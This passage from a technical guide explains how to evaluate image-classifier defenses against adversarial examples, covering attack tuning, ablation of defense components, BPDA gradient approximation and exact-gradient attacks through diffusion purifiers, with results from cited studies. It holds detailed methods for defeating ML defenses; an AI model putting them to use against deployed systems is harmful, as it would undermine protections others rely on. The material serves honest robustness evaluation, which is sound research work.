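Training the detector on high-confidence adversarial examples didn't fix it. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, trained a separate detector for each confidence level of the Carlini-Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10, the detection rate fell from 89 percent at confidence 0 to 43 percent at confidence 20. A detector trained on examples from five levels together caught less than 45 percent of the attacks at each level.

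An attack that ignores the defense is a reasonable early test, though its failure would prove little. Evaluators also need to vary settings together. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) reports that the researchers who proposed a defense against reconstructing training images had tried a higher learning rate and a different loss only separately. They missed a weakness that appeared when Smith and colleagues changed both.

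### When to stop tuning

Tuning is finished when more steps, other step sizes and further restarts no longer lower the defense's accuracy. If it still seems robust, the evaluator moves on to tailoring. The loss can show earlier that tuning won't help. Against the defense that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as its proposers had used. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. When they plotted the loss around clean images, they saw plateaus separated by sudden jumps.

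If the loss is still rising steadily when the attack ends, running it longer may be enough. If the loss is erratic or flat, or there is another warning sign such as failure with an unlimited budget, the evaluator should look for a bug or a problem with the gradient. If the loss gets very high but the inputs still don't meet the written success condition, the attack needs a different loss.

A tailored attack needs the same convergence checks. One of the thirteen defenses used adversarially trained detectors, and Tramèr and colleagues lowered the robust accuracy of one version from 30 to 11 percent. They stopped there because increasing the steps from 100 to 200 and using ten restarts lowered it by only about one more percentage point. The defense was also simple and showed no sign of gradient masking, and their attack was simple enough that a hidden mistake was unlikely.

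## Finding which part of the defense carries its robustness

If a well-tuned standard attack still fails, the evaluator needs to know which parts of the defense to target. Evaluators usually find out by ablation, which means removing or freezing parts one at a time to measure what each contributes. Sometimes a complicated defense depends on a single component. In other cases, the underlying model was already robust and the added parts contribute nothing.

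### The ablation procedure

Defenders use ablation too, but they usually retrain the model each time. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) describes removing one training technique, such as adversarial training, retraining the model, and comparing the results. An attacker instead removes parts of a finished model without retraining it. This takes much less compute, but it can't show how much a training technique contributed.

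The attacker's version has five steps.

1. List every component that runs at test time: preprocessing, networks, terms in a score, sources of randomness, the rule that combines the outputs, and any detector.
2. Run the same attack at the same budget on an undefended version of the model. If the defense includes adversarial training, also attack a model that has adversarial training and nothing else.
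3. Attack each component alone.
4. Remove or freeze each component in turn and repeat the attack on what is left. Removing a preprocessing step means passing the image through unchanged. Freezing a random component means giving it the same random draws every time.
5. Aim the final attack at the component whose failure is enough to meet the success condition.

Checking clean accuracy after each removal helps interpret the attack results. A network trained on preprocessed images may misclassify images that haven't been preprocessed, and low accuracy under attack would then be little evidence that the preprocessing made the network robust.

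Carlini and colleagues recommend removing combinations of components as well. If two components each make the gradient useless, removing only one leaves it useless, so neither appears to matter. Sometimes the part to remove is in the attack code. The original evaluation of a defense called Sabre used an attack that wrapped a gradient approximation around a step that was already differentiable. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that, without the wrapper, the same attack reduced accuracy on handwritten digits to below 5 percent.

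Comparing a defense with the baselines in step 2 can be enough to refute a claim about it. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined nine defenses that run extra computation on each test image, either to clean the image or to adjust the network. It compared each defense with its static model, which is the same classifier without the extra computation. All nine defenses were less robust than originally reported, and four were weaker than their own static models. Another had a reported robust accuracy of 79.2 percent on CIFAR-10, but a stronger attack reduced it to 66.6 percent, the same as its static model.

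The clearest gain came from a defense that cleans images with a generative model. Its static model had no robustness, while the full defense had 33.7 percent robustness, about half the originally reported figure. The defense also took 176 times as long to classify an image.

### Blocked attacks and blocked gradients

If an attack succeeds only after the evaluator removes a component, that component may neutralize adversarial examples, or it may just keep the attack from finding them. To tell which, the evaluator removes the component while the attack runs, then restores it and tests the resulting images on the complete defense.

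The two-pixel classifier with its logits multiplied by 1,000 is a simple example. PGD finds the adversarial example (0.53, 0.38) only when the multiplication is removed, but the classifier still gets that image wrong when the multiplication is restored. The multiplication therefore only kept PGD from getting a useful gradient.

| Accuracy with the component removed | Accuracy on the same images with it restored | Likely explanation |
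|---|---|---|
| Stays high | Stays high | Something else is stopping the attack |
| Falls | Falls | The component mainly stopped the gradient |
| Falls | Stays high | Either the component resists attacks or these images don't carry over to the full defense |

Zhang and colleagues ran this test on the defense that combines random noise with an ensemble of a network's inner layers. Each chosen layer has its own small classifier, and a rule called CrossMax merges the classifiers' logits. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits. From the resulting scores, it subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, then takes the third-highest remaining score for each class.

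When Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, their attack succeeded reliably. This could still have meant that CrossMax provided all the robustness, so they tested the same images on the original defense. Its accuracy fell too, as these results for CIFAR-10 show:

| Attack | Robust accuracy of the full defense |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8 percent |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 percent |
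| PGD with CrossMax removed during the attack | 32.6 percent |
| The same, averaging gradients over the random noise (EOT) | 27.5 percent |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a margin loss | 11.3 percent |

Removing CrossMax caused the largest single drop in robustness. Zhang and colleagues also froze the random noise and plotted the loss around an image. The surface became much smoother but still had a large local minimum, so the noise was only part of the problem.

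A component can block gradients even if it is fully differentiable. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a small network that does this when placed in front of a classifier, so an evaluator shouldn't test only the parts that have no gradient.

The test can mislead if the attack on the reduced model is poor. SODEF, one of the nine defenses in the study by Croce and colleagues, takes an adversarially trained classifier and adds a layer that solves a differential equation. Its proposers had attacked the classifier without that layer and tried the resulting images on SODEF. When Croce and colleagues repeated this on 1,000 images, SODEF's accuracy was 60.9 percent, compared with 53.9 percent for the classifier alone.

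But SODEF's original evaluation used AutoAttack, which by default returns the original image if it finds no adversarial example, so most of the "attacked" images were clean. AutoAttack also doesn't try to increase the model's confidence in a wrong answer once it finds one, so its examples may not transfer well to another model. Croce and colleagues ran a variant of PGD on every image to maximize the loss, which reduced SODEF's accuracy to 52.2 percent. SODEF classified only 17 fewer images correctly than the classifier alone, so the safest conclusion is that the extra layer added no robustness.

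High accuracy after restoring a component is also weak evidence if the component changes images a lot. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares several purifiers on clean images. Blurring and JPEG compression leave an image nearly unchanged, so an attacker can ignore them when computing gradients. Diffusion purifiers, which add noise to an image and then regenerate it, change even clean images considerably, and ignoring them works much less well.

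### A classifier with four score terms

The generative classifier whose code appeared earlier as a loop comes from Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*. It measures how well each class accounts for an image. For class k, each of the ten hidden vectors η gets this score:

$$\text{score} = -\|x - x^*\|_2^2 \;-\; \mathrm{CE}(y^*, k) \;+\; \log p(\eta) \;-\; \log q(\eta)$$

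The first term penalizes the difference between the image x and its reconstruction x\*. The second, the label term, is the cross-entropy between the reconstructed label y\* and class k. The last two terms compare how likely η is in general with how likely it is under the encoder's distribution for this image and class. The logit for class k is the log of the average exp(score) over the ten vectors.

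Li and colleagues checked for gradient masking by trying attacks that don't use the model's gradients. On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3, PGD left 29.7 percent accuracy, while an attack that estimates gradients from the logits left 79.0 percent, so they concluded that masking was unlikely. However, such attacks also do badly against randomized models, so this check couldn't rule out a problem caused by the random draws. The classifier also kept some accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which was a warning sign because that budget is enough to turn every pixel the same grey.

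Tramèr and colleagues doubted that all four terms mattered equally. After more PGD steps and more random samples had not improved the attack, they compared the size of each term for the correct class and for the other classes, and found that only the label term differed much.

A term that is the same for every class can't affect the predicted class, because it shifts all the logits equally. Suppose the other three terms add up to −50 for every class, while the label term contributes −0.1 for the correct class and −6 for a wrong one. If all ten vectors have the same score, the logits are −50.1 and −56, and the gap comes entirely from the label term. An attacker can therefore drop the other three terms, which leaves a much simpler loss to optimize.

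Tramèr and colleagues therefore used PGD to increase the cross-entropy of the label term for the correct class. During the attack, they drew 100 hidden vectors instead of ten to make the gradient less noisy, then tested the resulting images on the original classifier. Accuracy fell below 5 percent on digits and on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

Before this, they had tried random perturbations, and a few thousand tries per image had cut accuracy on digits below 50 percent. This happened because the classifier's scores varied so much between draws that even an unmodified test image had a 5 to 10 percent chance of misclassification on each query, not because the classifier was especially sensitive to noise. An attacker could resubmit the same image until the classifier got it wrong. At 5 percent per query, the chance of at least one error in 100 tries is over 99 percent. Drawing more hidden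 vectors would fix this but make classification slower.

*Keep It Real* (2025) reports that a diffusion purifier's output varied visibly between runs on the same image, and that this variation caused errors on images the model otherwise classified correctly. Evaluators of any randomized defense need to know how often it fails on clean images by chance before they count an occasional error as a successful attack.

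The generative classifier also had a detector, which rejects an image if its class probabilities are unusual for the predicted class. The attack on the label term ignored the detector, but the detector still caught only 20 percent of the adversarial digits and 10 percent of the adversarial CIFAR-10 images. Tramèr and colleagues then beat the classifier and detector together on every CIFAR-10 image by making its internal features match those of a benign image from another class. Li and colleagues had earlier attacked both together too. The detector caught fewer of their images, but the classifier labeled more of them correctly, which they took as a sign that an attacker couldn't beat both.

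On digits, each adversarial example worked only about 90 percent of the time. To find out why, they fixed the random seed so that the same image always produced the same hidden vectors, which didn't affect the model's accuracy. They then attacked the label term again, stopping as soon as the image also fooled the detector, and succeeded every time. Because they had changed the attack as well as the seed, the fixed seed may not explain all of the improvement. But the earlier failure rate also matches the classifier's error rate on unmodified digits, which suggests that the failures came from the random draws.

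### ME-Net and the effect of training

Ablation traced ME-Net's remaining robustness to its training. In *ME-Net*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) drop random pixels from an image and fill in the gaps with matrix estimation, which reconstructs an incomplete table of numbers by assuming it has a simple overall structure. They train the network on ten masked and reconstructed copies of each image, and apply one random mask at test time. They argued that masking breaks up the carefully arranged perturbation and that the extra copies give the network more varied training data.

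Yang and colleagues reported that ME-Net alone had 40.8 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under 1,000 steps of PGD with BPDA. With adversarial training added, it reached 52.8 percent, compared with 45.0 percent for adversarial training alone. Yang and colleagues also designed two adaptive attacks to improve on PGD with BPDA, but both were weaker, leaving ME-Net alone at 41.5 and 64.9 percent.

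Tramèr and colleagues studied a version with a faster reconstruction method. They first reproduced the original attack, which left 35 percent accuracy, or 50 percent with adversarial training. That attack used many random starts but didn't average over the random masks within each step. When they averaged the gradient over 40 masks, accuracy fell to 15 percent, or 32 percent with adversarial training.

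To find out why the attack didn't do even better on the basic version, they examined the components separately. The reconstruction did very little. Its output was almost identical to the masked image, although the attack had used BPDA as if the whole preprocessing step returned the original image. They then removed the preprocessing and attacked the bare classifier, but couldn't get its accuracy below 10 percent.

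In Yang and colleagues' tests, an ordinary network had zero accuracy under attack, so the bare ME-Net classifier gets about 10 points of accuracy from its training on masked images. The full defense scores only about 5 points higher. A better attack could lower both figures, so this split is approximate, but it supports Yang and colleagues' second reason much more than their first.

The bare classifier's gradients were easy for a person to interpret, as they often are in adversarially trained models, and Tramèr and colleagues saw this as another sign of real robustness. This is weaker evidence than it seemed, because Zhang and colleagues later broke a defense whose gradients were also highly interpretable.

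The same averaging attack reduced the accuracy of the basic version with the slower reconstruction method to 13 percent. The evaluators did not attack the adversarially trained version of that model, which produced the 52.8 percent figure, because training a copy would have taken about ten years of processor time.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports a similar result for purifiers that protect AI agents that read images of online store pages. All the robustness came from the overall amount of noise the purifier added. The parts that used each page to estimate where or how much noise to add contributed nothing.

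### Combining weak defenses

A defense made of weak parts might still be strong, because an attacker has to beat every part with the same image. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested this on three combinations in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. For each dataset, they sampled 100 test images and kept those the model classified correctly. They then searched for the smallest successful perturbation and compared its average L2 size with and without the defense.

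The first combination, feature squeezing, runs the classifier on the original image, on a copy with fewer colours and on a smoothed copy. It rejects the image if the three outputs differ too much. Reducing colours is meant to remove small changes to many pixels, and smoothing to remove large changes to a few.

The second combines a general classifier with specialists that each know only some of the classes, and becomes suspicious when they disagree. The third rejects an image if any of three independently designed detectors does. In all three cases, the attack succeeded on every image or reliably enough to measure the perturbation it needed:

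| Defense | Dataset | Undefended | Strongest part alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| General classifier and specialists | Digits | 1.38 | Not reported | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | Not reported | 0.18 |

Smoothing gave almost no protection by itself. On CIFAR-10, the combined squeezing defense appears weaker than colour reduction alone, probably because the attack on colour reduction didn't find the smallest perturbations. That attack ignored the rounding when computing gradients and relied on coming across images that were still adversarial after rounding. The attack on the combined defense also followed the gradient through the smoothed copy.

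Warren He and colleagues concluded that combining weak defenses isn't enough to make a strong one. The specialists increased the perturbation an attack needed by 81 percent, and the three detectors increased it by about 60 percent. But the perturbations remained small, and a better search might have found smaller ones, as the colour-reduction result shows.

One suspected reason the three detectors helped so little is that an image that fools one often fools another. Images made to fool a detector that reads the network's inner layers also fooled the other two 51 and 92 percent of the time. Images made to fool the detector that looks at the final hidden layer fooled the others only 21 and 18 percent of the time. Measuring these rates helps an attacker decide which detector to target first.

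An ensemble is also easier to attack when its networks are similar. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* reports that ordinary PGD beat a randomly switching ensemble without averaging over the random choices, because the members all had the same architecture and one adversarial example worked on all of them.

### Comparing with adversarial training alone

A defense combined with adversarial training can be less robust than adversarial training alone if its other parts interfere with the attack used in training. The network then trains on weak adversarial examples and never learns to resist strong ones. An evaluation that uses a similar attack won't reveal the problem.

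ME-Net's training attack, for example, used a gradient from a single random mask at each step, which is the weakness that Tramèr and colleagues exploited by averaging. These are the CIFAR-10 results for four combinations, at a budget of about 8/255, from Athalye and colleagues for the first and Tramèr and colleagues for the others:

| Added to adversarial training | Original attack | Stronger attack | Adversarial training alone |
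|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values encoded as strings of bits | 80 percent | 30 percent | About 50 percent |
| Keeping only the largest outputs of each layer | 50.0 percent | 0.16 percent | Over 40 percent |
| ME-Net, faster reconstruction | 50 percent | 32 percent | Over 40 percent |
| Mixup Inference | About 57 percent | 43.9 percent | 42.5 percent |

The defense that keeps only the largest outputs lost nearly all of its robustness. Its loss function jumps so erratically that the attack used during adversarial training is unlikely to find the worst perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues also suspected that the jumps could create new adversarial examples near images that an ordinary network would classify with confidence.

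Yang and colleagues compared ME-Net with adversarial training alone and found a gain of almost eight points. But PGD works well against an ordinary adversarially trained network, while their version of it worked poorly against ME-Net's random masks. A fair comparison uses the strongest available attack on each model, even if the attacks differ.

### When breaking each part is not enough

Ablation can identify the wrong part if the components interact. For example, a term may hardly vary between classes on clean images but vary more on perturbed ones. An attack that drops this term would then produce images that the full defense still classifies correctly. For this reason, Tramèr and colleagues tested their attack on the label term against the complete generative classifier, with all four terms and the original number of random draws.

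An attacker can sometimes beat each part of a defense separately and still fail against the whole. One example is a detector that rejects an image if changing its label takes too many gradient steps, or if adding random noise changes the classifier's probabilities too much.

An adversarial example with high confidence passes the noise test but tends to fail the step count, because it is far from the boundary between classes. One that only just crosses the boundary tends to pass the step count and fail the noise test. Attacking one test alone therefore tends to produce an image that fails the other. Tramèr and colleagues searched between the original image and a confident adversarial example for a point that passed both tests. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero, and the detector flagged none of the images.

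## Building a differentiable version of the defense

Once the evaluator knows which component stops the gradient, they need to get a useful gradient past it. Evaluators would normally try the options below in order, from least to most intrusive.

1. Rewrite the component in a library with automatic differentiation, which computes gradients for any code built from its operations.
2. Remove steps that don't affect the decision or that are numerically unstable.
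3. Keep the component, but treat it as the identity function (whose output equals its input) when computing gradients.
4. Do the same with a closer approximation, such as a smooth formula or a network trained to imitate the component.
5. Change variables, so that the attack searches only among inputs that the component leaves alone.

As with ablation, each image found this way still has to fool the original defense.

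### Rewriting and simplifying the code

Some preprocessing steps, such as the robust sparse Fourier transform, are already differentiable. This transform is a defense against L0 attacks, which may change only a few pixels but by any amount. It splits an image into frequency components, keeps the k largest, turns them back into an image and repeats this several times. The classifier was trained on images processed this way, and its claimed accuracy was over 75 percent on handwritten digits with up to 55 changed pixels. That claim was implausible because earlier research had found that changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a different digit.

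The evidence for the defense was that adversarial examples made for the classifier alone stopped working after the transform. Tramèr and colleagues rewrote the transform in a library with automatic differentiation and found that all of it was differentiable. They then ran Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack on the transform and classifier together, with no other changes. The attack changed a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended model.

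Other defenses are mathematically differentiable, but rounding in computer arithmetic can make their computed gradients useless. One example is the ensemble described earlier, whose sigmoid, softmax and two logarithms ruined its gradients. It uses error-correcting codes. Each class has a codeword made of bits, and each network predicts one bit from the image. The defense picks the class whose codeword is closest to the predictions. The sigmoid maps each network's output to between 0 and 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid of 20 rounds to exactly 1, so the computed gradient is zero.

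The original paper reported 57 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.031 and nearly 40 percent at 0.5, and cited the decline as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues saw the results as evidence of gradient masking, because accuracy should reach zero at a budget as large as 0.5.

The attackers removed the sigmoid and the logarithm that followed it, and replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss. The defense's accuracy at a perturbation bound of 0.031 fell below 20 percent. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes, with five random starts per class, and counted an attack as successful if it fooled the model at any step, not only the last. This brought accuracy below 5 percent.

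Removing a logarithm applied to the class scores doesn't affect the decision, because a logarithm never changes which score is highest. But removing a sigmoid that is applied before several outputs are combined can change which class scores highest.

### Deriving BPDA

Rounding, JPEG compression and similar steps have no useful gradient however carefully the evaluator rewrites them. Suppose a defense passes an image x through such a step g, and let L(u) be the attacker's loss when the classifier receives the image u. By the chain rule,

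$$\nabla_x L(g(x)) = J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_u L(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

Here J_g(x) is the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each output value of g changes with each input value. If g rounds pixels, a tiny change to the input almost never changes the output, so every entry is zero and so is the product. The second factor, the classifier's own gradient, is perfectly usable. BPDA therefore replaces only the first factor. The attacker chooses a differentiable function ĝ that behaves roughly like g, and computes

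$$\nabla_x L(g(x)) \approx J_{\hat g}(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_u L(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

Many preprocessing steps are meant to leave a clean image nearly unchanged, so the simplest choice is ĝ(x) = x. Its Jacobian is the identity matrix, and the formula reduces to the classifier's gradient at the processed image:

$$\nabla_x L(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u L(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

Athalye and colleagues point out that this special case is the straight-through estimator, which researchers already used for training networks with non-differentiable parts. The attacker runs the image through the real g, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and uses that gradient to update the unprocessed image.

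The attack keeps the real g in the forward pass because it would otherwise optimize against a different classifier from the one it is meant to fool. In a one-pixel example, the pixel starts at 0.38 and the attack may change it by at most 0.1. The defense rounds the pixel to one decimal place, with halves rounded up, and the classifier switches from class A to class B when the value it receives is above 0.42. The loss is that value minus 0.42, and the attack raises the pixel in steps of 0.001 until the loss is positive.

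| Forward pass | Backward pass | Where the attack stops | Output of the real defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Rounding | 0.380, because the gradient is zero | 0.4, class A |
| Identity | Identity | 0.421, where the loss turns positive | 0.4, class A |
| Rounding | Identity (BPDA) | 0.450, where the loss turns positive | 0.5, class B |

The attack that ignores rounding stops too early because the loss it uses isn't the defense's loss. An attack that always used its whole budget would also have passed 0.45, since a single pixel leaves only one useful direction. With thousands of pixels, the classifier's gradient at the unprocessed image can point in a different direction from its gradient at the processed one, and a larger step doesn't correct the direction. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both passes, the attack was many times less effective against one defense and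 ineffective against another.

BPDA usually needs more steps than ordinary PGD because each gradient is slightly wrong. It also works best when applied only to the parts of the defense that lack a good gradient. Approximating a part that already has one can weaken the attack, as it did in the original evaluation of Sabre.

### Where the identity is close enough

Athalye and colleagues used the identity as the backward-pass approximation for several image transformations that another group had proposed as ImageNet defenses. BPDA alone was enough against JPEG compression and a reduction in the number of colour levels. Two other transformations also made random choices, so the attack had to average over those choices. The group had reported over 60 percent accuracy for its strongest defenses. The attack reduced this to zero at the smallest budget the group had considered, and made the model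 output the attackers' chosen class every time.

JPEG compression still appears in new proposals. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* tested it on 60 online store pages read by an AI agent. Accuracy was 40.0 percent against an attacker who didn't know about the compression, and fell to 8.3 percent when the attacker used BPDA through JPEG, though the lower figure also takes the worst result from several perturbations of each page.

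PixelDefend, one of the nine defenses from 2018, uses a generative model to search near the input for the image that the model assigns the highest probability, and classifies that image instead. The paper claimed 46 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 0.031. It dismissed attacks on the whole defense, arguing that the gradient would vanish over such a long computation and would take too much compute to calculate.

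The output of PixelDefend's search is always within ε of its input, so BPDA needs no gradient through the search. BPDA reduced accuracy to 9 percent, while an attack that used a stand-in for the search in both the forward and backward passes failed completely. Combining PixelDefend with adversarial training gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

### Closer approximations

The identity isn't an option when a step's output has a different form from its input. Thermometer encoding, the defense that turns pixel values into strings of bits, is such a case. With l levels, it replaces a pixel value x with l bits, where bit k is 1 if x is greater than k/l. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues used this stand-in for bit k:

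$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1\big)$$

For x = 0.66, the ten values are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding every positive value up to 1 gives the true code. The first six values rise with x at a rate of 1 and the others don't change, so the gradient for the pixel is the sum of the classifier's gradients for the six bits that are on. This approximation is crude because the seventh bit adds nothing to the gradient, even though raising the pixel above 0.70 would switch it on.

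The approximation was still good enough. In the defense's original evaluation, an attack that worked on the bits directly reduced a model without adversarial training to 50 percent accuracy. BPDA reduced it to 1 percent at half that budget and to zero at the full budget of 0.031. BPDA also cut the adversarially trained version from 80 percent to 30, lower than the accuracy of adversarial training alone. The original evaluation had contained a warning sign, because adversarial examples made for a different model reduced that version's accuracy to 67 percent, which meant that an attack without access to the defense had beaten one with full access.

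If a component is too complicated to replace with a formula, the attacker can train a network to imitate it. *Keep It Real* tried this on purifiers that compress and decompress an image before classification. Most of the compressors were neural networks. The paper trained a U-Net, a common type of network that turns one image into another, on pairs of images before and after compression, some with added noise. During the attack, the forward pass used the real compressor, and the U-Net supplied the gradient.

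The table shows accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 8/255. "Own gradient" means the gradient of the compressor itself or, for JPEG, of a smoothed version. "Realism" is how natural the decompressed images look. Compressors with high realism generate plausible detail to replace what they discarded.

| Compressor | No attack | Own gradient | Identity | U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7 | 78.7 | 3.2 | 0.02 |
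| JPEG | 70.3 | 5.2 | 10.0 | 0.2 |
| ELIC | 60.0 | 9.0 | 27.2 | 5.0 |
| HiFiC (high realism) | 61.5 | 6.7 | 32.2 | 8.0 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0 | 8.6 | 33.6 | 12.1 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7 | 23.9 | 50.8 | 26.6 |

Hyperprior had seemed immune to attack only because it masked its gradient. The researchers confirmed this with a control that works for any defense. They replaced Hyperprior's gradient with a random vector, and the attack did about equally well, so the original gradient contained no useful information.

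The second and last attack columns are hard to compare because the U-Net attack ran for 100 steps and the attack using the compressor's own gradient ran for only 10. With 400 steps, the compressor's own gradient lowered accuracy with JPEG from about 5 percent to 0.02, so attacking JPEG didn't require a U-Net.

CRDR with high realism held up best, and *Keep It Real* concludes that realism provides genuine robustness, but much of that robustness disappeared under longer attacks. On a sample of 5,000 images, going from 10 to 400 steps lowered the high-realism version's accuracy from 24.4 to 6.5 percent at 8/255, and from 36.1 to 19.2 percent at 4/255. The low-realism version kept 7.7 percent at 4/255, so a difference remains. However, the high-realism version was also 16 points more accurate without an attack, and its accuracy was still falling slightly between 200 and 400 steps.

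### Changing variables

Defense-GAN resembles PixelDefend but uses a generator G that turns a short vector z into an image of a digit. To classify x, it searches for the z whose image G(z) is closest to x, using many steps of gradient descent from several random starts, and then classifies G(z). The Defense-GAN paper attacked the defense by differentiating through this whole search. Even with no limit on the perturbation, the attack fooled the strongest version less than 5 percent of the time, which suggests that the gradient was useless.

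Athalye and colleagues avoided the search by looking for adversarial examples among the images that the generator can produce:

$$\min_z\; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

The first term keeps the image close to the original, and ℓ is a loss that falls as the classifier moves toward a wrong answer. The gradient passes through G only once, so it neither vanishes nor explodes. The attack fooled the classifier on every image, with perturbations on average 1.46 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended classifier.

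The real Defense-GAN altered these images because its search is approximate and often finds a different z. The image generated from that z lacks the perturbation that fooled the classifier. Before building such an attack, evaluators can check for this by passing a few generated images through the defense and comparing the results with the originals.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" then used BPDA against Defense-GAN, as it had against PixelDefend. The attack succeeded on 45 percent of images, with perturbations up to about 2.7 times the average needed without the defense. It likely did worse than against PixelDefend partly because nothing keeps Defense-GAN's output within ε of its input, so the identity function approximates the defense less well. The defense's random starts may also produce different outputs for the same image.

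### Diffusion purifiers and approximate gradients

Diffusion models are generative models that learn to remove noise from images a little at a time. A diffusion purifier first adds enough random noise to drown out a perturbation, then removes the noise in many small steps:

$$x_T = \sqrt{\alpha}\, x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\; \epsilon_{\text{noise}}, \qquad x_{t-1} = D(x_t, z_t) \quad \text{for } t = T, \dots, 1$$

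Here α sets how much of the original image remains, D is one denoising step, and zₜ is fresh noise for that step. The classifier receives x₀. Each step is differentiable, so an attacker can in principle compute gradients with ordinary backpropagation, working backward from the output.

DiffPure, the best-known diffusion-based purifier, runs a deep network hundreds of times for each image (Kang, Song and Li, *DiffAttack*, 2023). Backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of every run, which seldom all fit in memory. Defenders therefore turned to approximations, and many evaluated their purifiers with BPDA. The DiffPure paper used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second differential equation to recover the gradient. This method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the solver's.

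*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) compared BPDA and the adjoint method with a third approximation, the surrogate process. It removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. The attacker uses this shorter process only to compute gradients. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure kept 81 percent accuracy against BPDA and 74 percent against the adjoint method, but only 47 percent against the surrogate. Another purifier, GDMP, fell from 76 percent under BPDA to 24 percent under the surrogate.

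The adjoint method also made SODEF, a classifier with an added differential-equation layer, seem about four points more robust than the classifier alone. When Lee and Kim used direct backpropagation instead, SODEF came out four points less robust. They recommend backpropagating through the full defense where possible, using the surrogate otherwise, and using the adjoint method only as a last resort. They also recommend PGD with averaging over the random noise instead of AutoAttack, which left DiffPure with 64 percent robust accuracy.

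A network trained to imitate the defense did much worse than the surrogate. *Keep It Real* trained a U-Net to imitate a diffusion purifier and used it to attack 100 images at 8/255. The attack didn't lower accuracy, which was 68 percent without it and 69 percent with it. The researchers suspect that the U-Net couldn't capture how much the purifier's output varies between runs. The experiment took about 2,000 GPU hours.

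Computing gradients through a shortened version of a defense can work better than using the exact gradient. *Keep It Real* tested a defense that applies JPEG compression 50 times in a row. Accuracy was 68 percent when the attack computed gradients through all 50 rounds, but 7 percent when it computed them through a single round and the resulting images were tested on the full defense. The extra rounds had blocked the gradient and added almost no protection.

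### Exact gradients through diffusion purifiers

An attacker who wants the exact gradient of a long purifier can save memory through checkpointing, which Kang and colleagues applied to these defenses:

1. Run the purifier forward and save the image and the noise at each step, but none of the network's internal results.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the purified image x₀.
3. Rerun the last denoising step from its saved image and noise, and carry the gradient back through that one step.
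4. Discard the internal results of that step and repeat for the step before it, until the gradient reaches the input.

Each backward step applies the chain rule once:

$$\nabla_{x_t} L = \left(\frac{\partial D(x_t, z_t)}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x_{t-1}} L$$

Only the saved images take up more memory as the number of steps grows, and they are small. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) found that this method roughly doubles the running time. The defense attacked in the paper included a purifier with 1,500 steps, and ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory after 150.

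Kang and colleagues also worried that the gradient would vanish over so many steps, so they added a loss term that pushes the partly denoised images away from the corresponding noisy ones. Their attack lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy to 47 percent, from the 71 percent reported with the adjoint method. *ADBM* (2024) and *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) both evaluate with plain PGD and checkpointed gradients.

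Checkpointing gives exact gradients only if it is implemented correctly. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reviewed earlier implementations and found several mistakes. Some code probably reran the denoising steps at slightly different times because of rounding, and some didn't reuse the noise from the forward pass. With the mistakes fixed and more averaging over the noise, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 62 to 48 percent on the same test, even though the new attack took only 10 steps.

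The most damaging mistake was omitting a gradient path in guided purifiers, which steer the partly denoised image toward the original input by comparing the two. This comparison gives the input a second path to the result, which basic checkpointing misses. The guidance is often itself a gradient, so differentiating through it requires second derivatives, which standard libraries don't compute by default. MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attack that omits this path has no meaningful gradient. MimicDiffusion reported about 92 percent robust accuracy. When Kassis and colleagues included the missing path, accuracy fell to 26 percent, even with a majority vote over 128 purified copies of each image.

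They also tested the extra loss term from *DiffAttack* with corrected gradients. The attack did equally well against DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with and without the term. In a test on ImageNet, DiffPure kept 42 percent accuracy when the attack included the term and 33 percent when it didn't. The term had apparently been compensating for incorrect gradients.

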